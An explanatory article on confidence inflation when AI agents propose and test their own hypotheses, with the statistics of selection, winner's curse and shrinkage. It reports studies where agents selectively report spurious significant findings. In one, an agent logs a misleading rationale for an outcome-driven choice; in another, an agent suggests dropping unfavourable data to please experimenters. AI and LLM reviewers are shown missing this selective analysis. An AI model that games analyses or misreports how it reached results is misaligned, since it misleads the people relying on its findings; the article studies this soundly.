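# Confidence inflation when an AI system proposes and then evaluates its own hypotheses

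## Why a hypothesis looks stronger when its proposer also tests it

Confidence inflation is the amount by which reported confidence, or measured performance, exceeds what fresh evidence would support. It tends to appear when the same system suggests an idea and decides whether it holds up. AI systems now do this routinely, as when a language model drafts an answer and then checks it, or when an agent (a language model that acts in steps, for example by reading files and running code) finds a pattern in a dataset and tests it on the same dataset. The proposer is the part of the system that generates hypotheses, answers or changes. The judge is whatever decides which of them to keep, which may be a statistical test, a score, a program, another model or a person. A candidate is a single hypothesis, analysis, answer or change that the judge evaluates.

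### Twenty outcomes and no effect

Suppose a researcher gives an agent the results of a randomised trial of a job-training programme. The trial recorded 20 outcomes for every participant, from income to hours of sleep. The outcomes are independent, so a chance difference on one tells us nothing about the others. The programme has no effect, but nobody knows this. The researcher asks for the most interesting finding. The agent compares the trained and untrained groups on every outcome and reports the one where they differ most clearly.

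For each outcome, the null hypothesis is that the programme has no effect on it. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) define the p-value in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* as the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as "significant". When there is no effect and the test is sound, the p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it is 0.05 or less 5% of the time. This is the false-positive rate, the share of cases without an effect in which the analyst reports one.

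But the agent ran 20 such tests and kept the best. The chance that all 20 p-values stay above 0.05 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the agent's reported result has a false-positive rate of about 64%, even though each test alone has a rate of 5%. In half of all such sets of 20 tests, the smallest p-value is below about 0.034, which would look respectable in a report.

Confidence intervals become unreliable along with the p-values. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes from a procedure that should capture the true value 95% of the time. The true effect here is zero, and the interval for the most striking outcome contains zero only if all 20 intervals do, so its coverage (how often it captures the true value) is 36%. The estimated effect is also too large on average, a distortion known as the winner's curse.

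The inflated confidence comes from selection, that is, from choosing which candidate to report or keep after seeing evidence about the candidates. Particle physicists scan thousands of places for a new particle, so they account for selection by reporting two numbers. Grosso and colleagues call these the local p-value, computed at the most striking spot, and the global p-value, the chance of a result at least that striking anywhere in the search. In the 20-outcome trial, a local p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a global one of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18.

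Real agents can report false positives more often than this calculation implies. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes measured at two dates (18 in all) and no effect on any of them. They asked four agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time. The instructions also let the agents choose which participants to include and what to control for, which probably explains why three of them exceeded 60%.

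### One test can be enough

Running only one test, a common defense, does not avoid this problem if the analyst chose the test by looking at the data. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, but this is guaranteed only if the analyst fixed the question in advance. If the agent in the example had charted the 20 differences, noticed that sleep stood out, and tested only sleep, its log would show a single p-value, but the false-positive rate would still be 64%.

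The usual name for this problem comes from Gelman and Loken's *The garden of forking paths* (2013). They distinguish "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a less obvious case, where the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They write the test as T(y; φ(y)), where the analysis choices φ depend on the data y. They claim that much published research fits the second case. Researchers who hear this criticism take it as an accusation of fishing, truthfully deny it, and conclude that their p-values are fine.

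Two studies of the menstrual cycle and behaviour, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, illustrate the point. The first counted days 6–14 as peak fertility, compared them with all other days, and found its effect in women generally. The second compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, dropped the rest, and found opposite effects in single and married women. Each set of choices was defensible, but neither team had registered its choices beforehand, and both found statistically significant results.

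A p-value depends on data that did not occur. It measures how often a procedure would mislead over many repetitions, and the procedure includes whatever the analyst would have done in each of them. A study can therefore be marked down for analyses nobody ran, which Gelman and Loken concede is somewhat paradoxical. They have some sympathy for the researcher who answers "we found what we found". But they argue that this researcher, who may keep the observation, has to give up the claim that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

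Even a mild dependence on the data when choosing which analysis to report can produce more false positives, and Gunsilius and colleagues work out a small example. An agent has two analyses available. It reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. This is a much weaker preference for good-looking results than always reporting the best one. With no true effect, the agent reports the first analysis half the time, and in those cases the chance that p is at most u is 2u − u². For u = 0.05 that is 9.75%, nearly double the nominal rate.

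Agents do look at the data before choosing how to analyse it. In the same paper, GPT-6-Luna reanalysed thousands of times the survey data from a famous 1994 article on fast-food employment before and after a minimum-wage rise. It inspected the data within the first tenth of its work in 94% of runs, and ran some analysis before writing any script in 97.9%. The instructions partly encouraged this, as the researchers acknowledge, but an ordinary user might write the same instructions.

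### From Tukey to double dipping

The worry is much older than AI. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, trace it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce (1839–1914), who required that a hypothesis be put as a question before making the observations that test it, and to the Dutch methodologist Adriaan de Groot, who held that the data that generated a prediction may not also be used to test it. The best-known version of the distinction comes from the statistician John Tukey, author of *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977). Exploratory analysis looks for patterns worth asking about, while confirmatory analysis tests a question fixed in advance. Gelman, in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), disagrees with so sharp a split and treats both as ways of checking a model. In *Circular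 analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticized "double dipping", the use of the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%).

In their demonstration, volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick out the voxels (small cubes of brain volume) that responded differently between conditions, and only afterwards divided the scans into a training half and a test half. They then tried to work out from the test half which task a volunteer had been doing, and their accuracy was above 90%, where guessing gives 50%. The same steps gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they instead chose the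 voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, they could no longer detect the task, but they could still identify the category of the object with about 75% accuracy. Only the category finding was real, and the double-dipped analysis could not distinguish it from the task finding.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that 42% of the papers were wrong. A paper's main claim may not rest on the affected analysis, and some distortions are small. Selecting and testing on the same data also does no harm when the test result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, likewise object to a blanket rule against using data twice.

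### Reused noise and shared error

Everything described so far comes from reusing the same noise. A chance fluctuation makes one outcome stand out and also makes its p-value small, so the analyst counts one piece of luck as two pieces of evidence. Held-out data, meaning data that had no influence on which candidate was chosen, remove the problem because the luck does not repeat. Gunsilius and colleagues took analysis programs that agents had written for their simulated employment trial and ran them unchanged on newly drawn data with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, about what a sound test should give. This shows that the code was sound and that the problem came from how the agents chose which code to report, and on which data.

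Fresh data do not remove shared error, a mistake that proposer and judge both make on the same item. Suppose the training programme taught people to fill in the income form more completely, so that trained participants seem to earn more. The agent proposes that the programme raises income, and the test appears to confirm this because it uses the same income column. A new trial with the same form will repeat the error, and a larger one will make the false result look stronger. Devezer and colleagues show the effect in a simulated regression whose true slope is 20. When the analysis ignores measurement error in the predictor, a sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 7.9 to 12.4, well below the true value. With suitable amounts of measurement error, such false results replicate almost perfectly.

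The same thing can happen when the judge is a language model. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 91% of the accepted answers are right (0.63 out of 0.69), so acceptance is evidence that an answer is right. But if the judge shares the model's misconceptions and also accepts 90% of the wrong answers, only 70% of the accepted answers are right, the same as without a judge. Anyone who still treats an accepted answer as 91% likely to be right is overconfident by 21 percentage points, and using the same judge on new questions doesn't reduce this overconfidence.

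Even a better judge mostly cannot catch reused noise, because the selected analysis often has nothing wrong with it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions from the same data, and on the immigration question they still did so after the researchers had shuffled the data to break any real link. Yet a separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, roughly what a journal article gives, but not the other 99. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only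 weakly, so a pass from any one of them was modest evidence.

Assigned beliefs may no longer steer the results of newer models. They had no effect when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. However, AI review still failed to detect selective analysis. In their minimum-wage runs, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses sound, and 99.5% after a second model audited the verdicts. Across those same runs, the agents chose any given measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, a pattern that a reviewer can't see from a single report.

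### Where this happens

The simplest case is a model checking its own answers. The model usually has no new evidence and rereads its work with the same knowledge and gaps that produced it, so the main danger is shared error. If it drafts several answers and keeps the one it scores highest, reused noise is also a problem, because a high score is partly luck.

Agents that do science face both problems at once, and so do agents in business. Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company's staff analyse such tests. Each additional comparison takes almost no effort, so analysts' time no longer limits how many they make, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. The company now audits finished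 sessions for requests and proposals that search across metrics or time windows for significance, or that extend an experiment after someone has seen its results.

Developers also use models to oversee other models, checking their answers for errors or their behaviour for rule-breaking, because there is too much output for people to read. If the two models were trained on similar material, they may miss the same problems. A developer who keeps whichever version the grader scores highest is also selecting partly for random errors in the grader's scores. An inflated score can lead people to place too much trust in a system they are about to deploy.

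### No intent required

None of this involves fabricated numbers. In the 20-outcome trial, every number is real and anyone can recompute it. Inflation doesn't require deliberate cheating either, although the two can be hard to tell apart. In some of the A/B sessions, the agent went along with experimenters who wanted a positive result and suggested dropping the days with unfavourable readings. In *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post about a food researcher's discredited studies, Gelman worried that attention to misconduct would mislead honest scientists into assuming their research is fine because they know they have falsified nothing.

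An agent can make the same inference about itself. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna, in the voice of a pro-immigration think tank, for the most compelling finding in an international survey on welfare. The agent first fixed a list of six welfare outcomes, then ran the same regression on each, noting in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It reported the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate", at p = 0.012. When the researchers reran the agent on subsets of the countries, it chose that analysis at 2.42 times its average rate on subsets where the result looked at least that strong.

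## Estimating how far the best of several candidates is overrated

In the trial with 20 outcomes and no effect, the winner's lead was all luck. Usually candidates differ in quality, and the best score reflects both quality and luck. A short calculation can separate the two if we can estimate how much the candidates really differ and how noisy their scores are.

### Splitting a winner's lead into merit and luck

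Suppose a proposer writes K candidates, such as alternative instructions for a language model. The judge scores each candidate by the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly with it. A candidate's true value is the percentage it would reach on an unlimited supply of such questions. Let the true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and let each score equal the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation e. The variance of the scores is then σ² = s² + e².

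If the scores of K candidates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the mean by σκ on average, where κ depends only on K. The value of κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

Only part of that lead is real. True differences account for a share h² = s²/σ² of the variance in scores. If the distributions are normal, a candidate that scores above the average is on average truly better by h² times the difference. This also holds for the candidate with the highest score, so on average its true lead is h²σκ and its score overstates that lead by (1 − h²)σκ.

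If the true values of four candidates have a spread of s = 3 percentage points, and any two candidates get different results on about a fifth of the questions, the noise on a 16-question test is about e = 8 points. This noise excludes luck that all candidates share, such as an easy set of questions, because they answer the same questions and shared luck cancels when we compare them. Then σ = √73 ≈ 8.5 and h² = 9/73 ≈ 0.12. The winner appears to lead the average candidate by 8.8 points, of which 7.7 are luck and 1.1 are real. Noise falls with the square root of the number of questions, so 256 questions give e = 2. This raises h² to 0.69, and the apparent lead of 3.7 points consists of 2.6 real points and 1.1 of luck.

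| Candidates | Test questions | Apparent lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16 | 21.4 | 2.6 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 256 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

(Percentage points, rounded, with s = 3.)

Trying more candidates on a short test finds better ones. The best of a hundred candidates tested on 16 questions has the same true lead as the best of four tested on 256, though finding it takes 1,600 scored answers instead of 1,024. But its score overstates that lead by about 16 times as much, and the overstatement can't be detected from the winning score alone. The same arithmetic applies when a model keeps the highest-rated of its own answers.

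Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave that name to the disappointment expected when someone picks the alternative with the highest estimated value, measured as the estimate minus the true value. With three equally good alternatives and a noise of one unit, the expected disappointment is 0.85 units. It shrinks when one alternative is clearly better, but more slowly than the original paper indicated. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in the simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 units, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time.

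### Why a threshold adds bias

The formula applies to the top-scoring candidate whether or not the system adopts it. Most systems adopt a candidate only if it scores above some threshold, such as the current version's score, and this adds bias even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) considers a change that lowers performance by e, measured by a judge with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e. Over all such changes, the measurement is right on average. But the change looks like an improvement only when the noise adds more than e, which happens 16% of the time, and the noise then adds 1.53e on average. If e is 8 points, a change that lowers performance by 8 points appears to raise it by about 4 on average when the system adopts it.

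How much bias the bar adds depends on how far it lies above the true value. Suppose the bar is statistical significance, at 1.96e. Effects that are truly zero but pass are overstated by 2.3e on average. An effect of 4e nearly always passes, so its average overstatement is only about 0.05e. Geneticists have long had this problem because they test many DNA variants against strict thresholds. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) write in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner’s Curse in Genetic Studies* that the effects reported from discovery samples are often "grossly inflated" compared with those in follow-up samples. A stricter threshold lets fewer false findings through, but it increases the overstatement of the weak effects that still pass.

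### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured both effects in loops where a language model improves its own instructions. In most runs, the model that proposed new instructions also answered the questions. It was a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each round, it was given its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and it wrote four rewrites. The loop scored these on the same selection set each round, which had 16, 64 or 256 questions, and adopted the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang used another 600 held-out questions per task to measure how good the instructions really were.

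In a first set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including the rejected ones, on held-out questions, and found that most were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. With 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the other rewrites in its round was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead. The formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.06 across nine settings. The error fell to 0.03 when Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects, which included a few very harmful rewrites.

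That check used the true spread of the candidates, which a user would not normally know but can estimate from the loop's records. To estimate e², the user computes the variance across questions of the difference between two candidates' results, averages it over all pairs, and divides half that average by the number of questions. Subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' scores gives s². Such estimates predicted the real share of the lead with an average error of 0.10, but an estimate from any single run is rough, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 at 16 questions.

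The results also showed the effect of the threshold, which requires a rewrite to beat the current instruction. For rewrites adopted in the first round on 16 questions, the model predicts an average overstatement of 6.0 points if the calculation ignores this requirement and 9.0 if it includes it. The observed average was 9.1. The agreement is partly luck, since the prediction was several points off in individual settings (for instance, 7.0 against an observed 12.9 on Banking77).

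Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study with new held-out questions and eight runs for each combination of model, task and rule. In loops that used 16 questions, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions raised the selection score by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

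Much of this inflation built up across rounds because every round reused the same questions. With 16 questions, the inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 from the eleventh round on. The formula assumes fresh questions, so it cannot predict this buildup.

The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. On TREC, larger sets raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on GSM8K they made no clear difference. An earlier sign that loops with 16 questions do harm on Banking77 did not recur. Two stricter rules for adopting rewrites also failed to beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better. One chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The other adopted a rewrite only if its estimated true effect was positive after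 a correction based on pilot runs. Loops using these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points lower, respectively, than loops using the simple rule, but neither difference was significant.

These two failures are surprising because both rules improved single decisions made on fresh questions. Hu and Tang suggest that reuse has a side effect they call lock-in. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later rewrites have to beat, so the simple rule becomes stricter on its own. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

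### Prompt optimizers and a cheap check

The overstatement also occurs with larger models and better starting instructions. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an instruction that was already competent. They also tested two widely available prompt optimizers, which are programs that automatically search for better instructions. GEPA uses a model to analyze failures, rewrites the instruction, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed list of instructions and searches it. In the table, the apparent gain is the improvement on the questions used for selection, and the real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out questions.

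| System and task | Apparent gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Apparent gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA from one sentence, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
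| GEPA from its own best result, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from its own best result, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A candidate with an inflated score can still be a good choice. GEPA's real gains were about as large with 16 validation questions as with 256, because scoring each instruction on fewer questions let it try roughly ten times as many instructions on the same budget. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same list in both cases, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures do not undermine them. The figures do show that an optimizer's own validation score can be a very poor estimate of its progress. The formula is only a rough guide here, because where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9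 times the predicted value.

It works much better to score both the starting instruction and the current one, near the end of a run, on 64 questions that the loop has never used for selection. This takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number a 16-question loop uses to score its candidates. In Hu and Tang's data, the loop's own figure overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5. Scoring on the 64 questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. That is still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2, so it would take a few hundred unused questions to tell whether a gain of a few points is real.

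In all of these experiments, the candidates were instructions, each task had one right answer, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang did not test agents or code. If an agent's results vary between attempts, its scores are noisier, and the formula gives a larger overstatement for the same spread of true values.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian statisticians can object that selection needs no correction. They start from a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before seeing any data, and update it to a posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. Dawid argued in 1994 that because the posterior already takes all the data into account, it must be the same whether the statistician chose a candidate in advance or because of its high score. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains why this is logically sound and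 why it should still make people uneasy.

Shrinkage corrects the overrating by pulling each score towards the average. If the prior for a candidate's true value is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected true value after a score y is m + h²(y − m). Suppose the average candidate in the earlier example gets 60% right. On the 16-question test, the best of four scores 68.8 on average, which shrinks to 61.1 and matches the true lead of 1.1 points. The best of 100 scores 81.4 on average, which shrinks to 62.6 and also matches the true lead. K does not appear in the rule because a larger search affects the estimate only by producing a higher score.

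Senn showed this by simulation. He drew ten true values with a standard deviation of 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 2, and repeated this a thousand times. In half the repetitions he picked one of the ten at random, and in the other half he picked the highest scorer. The theory gives h² = 0.2, so a score of 3 should correspond to an average true value of 0.6. The estimated slopes of true value against score were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Winners had higher scores, but at any given score they were no more overrated than the random picks.

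Shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. In the running example, a score of 72% on 16 questions shrinks to about 61.5%, while a score of 69% on 256 questions shrinks to about 66.2%, so the second candidate is the better choice.

With enough candidates, one can estimate the true value without a stated prior. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines a formula, first published in 1956, whose general form gives the expected true value as y + e² · d/dy log p(y), where p(y) is the density of all the scores, or how common scores near y are. The density falls steeply among the highest scores, so the derivative is negative there and the estimate is lower than y. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the shrinkage rule above. The method suits genetics because a study yields a huge number of scores from which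 to estimate p, but an agent that has tried four ideas has far too few.

### The prior has to describe this proposer

The objection is therefore correct, but only if the prior is right. A prior that says the true values are normal with a known mean and spread treats the whole population of candidates as already understood. The other candidates' scores then add nothing new about the population, so they cannot change the estimate for the winner. Senn finds this hard to accept when the candidates are related, such as drugs built around the same compound. One model's rewrites of a single instruction are related too. If nobody knows how good the family is, the other candidates' scores help estimate the winner's true value.

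For the same data, the assumption about how the candidates are related can change the estimate considerably. In one of Senn's examples, the prior mean is 0, the best candidate scores 3 and the others average 1. If the true values are independent, the estimate for the best candidate is 2, however many others there are. If there are 100 candidates and they all share a single unknown true value, his formula gives about 1.0. If the true values are related but not identical, the estimate can be as high as about 2.2.

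The correction also depends on whether the analyst still has the losing scores. In *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) calculated how to correct the winner's score when ten related candidates compete and the analyst uses only that score. In their example, a fairly typical winner scores 3.25. Ordinary shrinkage reduces this to 0.65, but the correct estimate, given that the score was the highest of ten, is 0.40. If the analyst uses all ten scores with the right prior, knowing that this one was the highest adds no information, as Dawid argued. A report that includes only the winner therefore omits some of the data that a Bayesian correction needs.

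Past results are the obvious source of a prior for an AI system's candidates, but it takes many of them. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, estimates that establishing a normal prior for drug effects from data would take dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of true effects. Past results may also be a biased sample. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, had 326,060 results from medical abstracts and still had to model how authors choose which results go into an abstract. A research agent that records only its successes also produces a biased sample.

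Hu and Tang's experiments show how specific the prior needs to be. In pilot runs with their smallest model on TREC, a rewrite raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average in the first round but lowered it by 9.4 in later rounds. A prior based on the first round would therefore have been badly wrong for the later rounds, even with the same model and task. A prior borrowed from another model on the same task still gave better single decisions on small fresh sets than the simple rule of keeping whichever version scores better. A prior from another task also beat that rule on 16 questions, but it did no better than an ordinary significance test. In the full runs on GSM8K, where the prior came from only one pilot run, the rule based on it ended 5.7 points below the simple rule.

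If the prior is pessimistic, a change also needs far more evidence than people might expect. When the noise is independent, Hu and Tang's best rule for a single decision is to adopt a change only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change. Suppose the average rewrite lowers the score by 5 points and s is 3, as before. A rewrite then needs a measured gain of just over 2 points on 256 questions, but 36 points on 16 questions, so a 16-question test can hardly ever justify adopting a rewrite from this proposer.

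### Shrinkage against other corrections

An analyst without a trustworthy prior can estimate one from the same experiment, using the average of the candidates as m and their spread, minus the noise, as s². *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares this version of shrinkage with the raw score and several other corrections in simulated randomised experiments. One is cross-fitting, in which the analyst picks a winner on each half of the data, scores it on the other half, and averages the two scores. Others include the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much picking the best inflates the score, and confidence intervals designed for winners.

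No method was best for everything. When the true difference between two treatments was zero or small, cross-fitting came closest to removing the average bias. When the difference was large (0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes), the raw score was best because the better treatment nearly always won, leaving little bias to correct. With only two or three candidates, shrinkage relies on a very unreliable estimate of s². If one candidate is far better than the rest, shrinkage lowers its score too much.

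Berman and colleagues also matched their simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests, where they estimated that 82% of variants had no effect. Of their settings, this is probably the closest to an AI system that proposes many small changes, most of them useless. With few variants, cross-fitting again had the least bias, but shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error, which reflects how widely estimates vary as well as their bias. As the number of variants rose towards ten, the bootstrap came to have a smaller mean squared error than shrinkage. Their new method for confidence intervals, based on empirical likelihood, does not assume a bell curve and came close to the intended 95% coverage.

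The best method also depends on what the estimate is for. The winning score should be compared with the chosen treatment's true value if the aim is to predict how that treatment will perform, and with the best treatment's true value if the aim is to learn how good the best available treatment is. These may be different treatments, and the gap between their true values is the regret, the amount lost by choosing wrongly. Correcting the winner's score afterwards does not reduce regret, and setting data aside for the correction can increase it, because that leaves less data for making the choice. In all the simulations where the treatments differed, picking the highest raw score on the full data gave the lowest regret. A team that only needs to choose a candidate can therefore use the uncorrected scores if they are all equally noisy, but it should not quote the winning score as an estimate of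 how well the winner will do.

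## Checking an agent on data that contain no effect

Correcting for an overrated winner requires the other candidates' scores, or at least a good estimate of how much the candidates differ. A research agent may not record this information, and no simple formula describes how it searches. Its user can still run it many times on null data, which are built or shuffled so that the effect under study is zero. The share of runs that end in a positive conclusion estimates the agent's false-positive rate on that task.

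### Building the null data

For a randomised trial, the easiest method is to shuffle the treatment column. If the job-training programme affects nobody, each participant would have had the same outcomes in either group, so the same outcomes were equally likely to appear with any other random assignment. Shuffling therefore sets the effect to zero and leaves the rest of the file as it was, including missing values, odd distributions and correlations between outcomes. The shuffle should follow the original randomisation. If the researchers assigned whole villages to the programme, the user should shuffle villages, not people. Columns that reveal the real assignment, such as hours of training attended, have to be shuffled together with the treatment column or removed.

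Shuffling reproduces real use less faithfully when the treatment was not randomly assigned. When Miao and colleagues shuffled their immigration data, the average gap between the estimates of agents with opposing beliefs shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. But this kind of shuffle can break the links between immigration and other features of a country, such as its wealth, so the agent avoids a difficulty it would face in real use. In monthly data, shuffling destroys the dependence between neighbouring months, and that dependence often produces convincing false patterns.

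Simulation avoids these problems, but simulated data can contain patterns that their author did not intend. Liu (2026) found such patterns in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, which tests whether agents can tell if financial returns are predictable. In one set of simulations, the random shocks came from a limited pool of historical values. Sequences of returns therefore recurred, and some of the agents' models forecast the next month's return by matching these sequences. Liu therefore took the main error rates from other samples, in which the shocks came from a normal distribution.

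Everything else should stay as in real use, including the prompt, model version, tools, documentation and step limit. The user should also decide in advance what counts as a positive conclusion and how to treat runs that end without one.

### How many runs

Suppose an agent reports an effect in 12 of 100 null datasets. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is roughly 6% to 20%. This result is good evidence that the rate exceeds 5%, since an agent with a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or more false positives in about 0.4% of such checks. But 100 datasets are too few to tell whether the rate is nearer 8% or 18%. With 48 false positives in 400 runs, the interval narrows to about 9% to 16%.

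Small checks are nearly useless for estimating an agent's false positive rate. One false positive in 20 runs gives an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 25%. Larger checks need not be expensive. Each of Miao and colleagues' agent runs took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a hundred would cost about $170.

These intervals assume that every run uses a new null dataset. Rerunning the agent on the same dataset adds less information, because a misleading pattern in the data tends to mislead it each time. Liu ran agents three times on each of 40 samples and estimated that differences between runs on the same sample made up 26 to 46% of the variance in the commercial agents' conclusions, with differences between samples making up the rest. At those values, 100 runs spread over 20 datasets give about as much information as 25 to 32 runs on separate datasets.

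### Agents looking for predictors of returns

Each agent in Liu's study received 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed candidate predictors. It had to build a model that would forecast returns better than the expanding historical mean, which is the average of all returns so far. The instructions allowed the agent to conclude that no model would. It could make 40 calls to run code and log specifications, and then had to conclude that its model would beat the mean, that it would not, or that it had found no predictability. Only the first conclusion counted as positive. A separate program scored the submitted models on the next 360 months, which the agents could not access.

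Of the 350 main samples, 110 contained no predictor of returns. In the other 240, one candidate explained 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variance in returns. For comparison, Liu applied a regression test to each of the eight candidates and to the average return over the past year, with Holm's correction for nine tests. This correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

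GPT-6.1 Terra reported that its model would beat the mean in 44% of the 110 null samples, Qwen3-32B in 35%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%. The Holm-adjusted test gave a false positive in 8%. The instructions set no significance level, so the agents broke no rule, and their rates reflect how much evidence each chose to require.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions that told the agent to report success only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification it had evaluated. The table shows the percentage of positive conclusions with and without this sentence. "Detection" refers to the 80 samples with the strongest predictor.

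| Judge | False positives, neutral | Detection, neutral | False positives, 5% rule | Detection, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | 74 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 59 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 | 71 | 1 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 44 | not run | not run |
| Holm-adjusted test | 8 | 56 | – | – |

(The neutral figures for Sol and Terra come from new runs made alongside the 5% runs, so they differ slightly from the first set.)

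The instruction nearly eliminated false positives, but it made two of the agents far too cautious. Sol detected 6% of the strongest predictors and Terra detected 15%, while a Holm-adjusted test strict enough to give 1% false positives would detect about 25%. The instruction reduced detection less for Opus, which found 45%, compared with about 39% for a test with a similar false-positive rate. Even for Opus, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1% to 8%, so the study can't confirm that the instruction keeps the rate at 5%.

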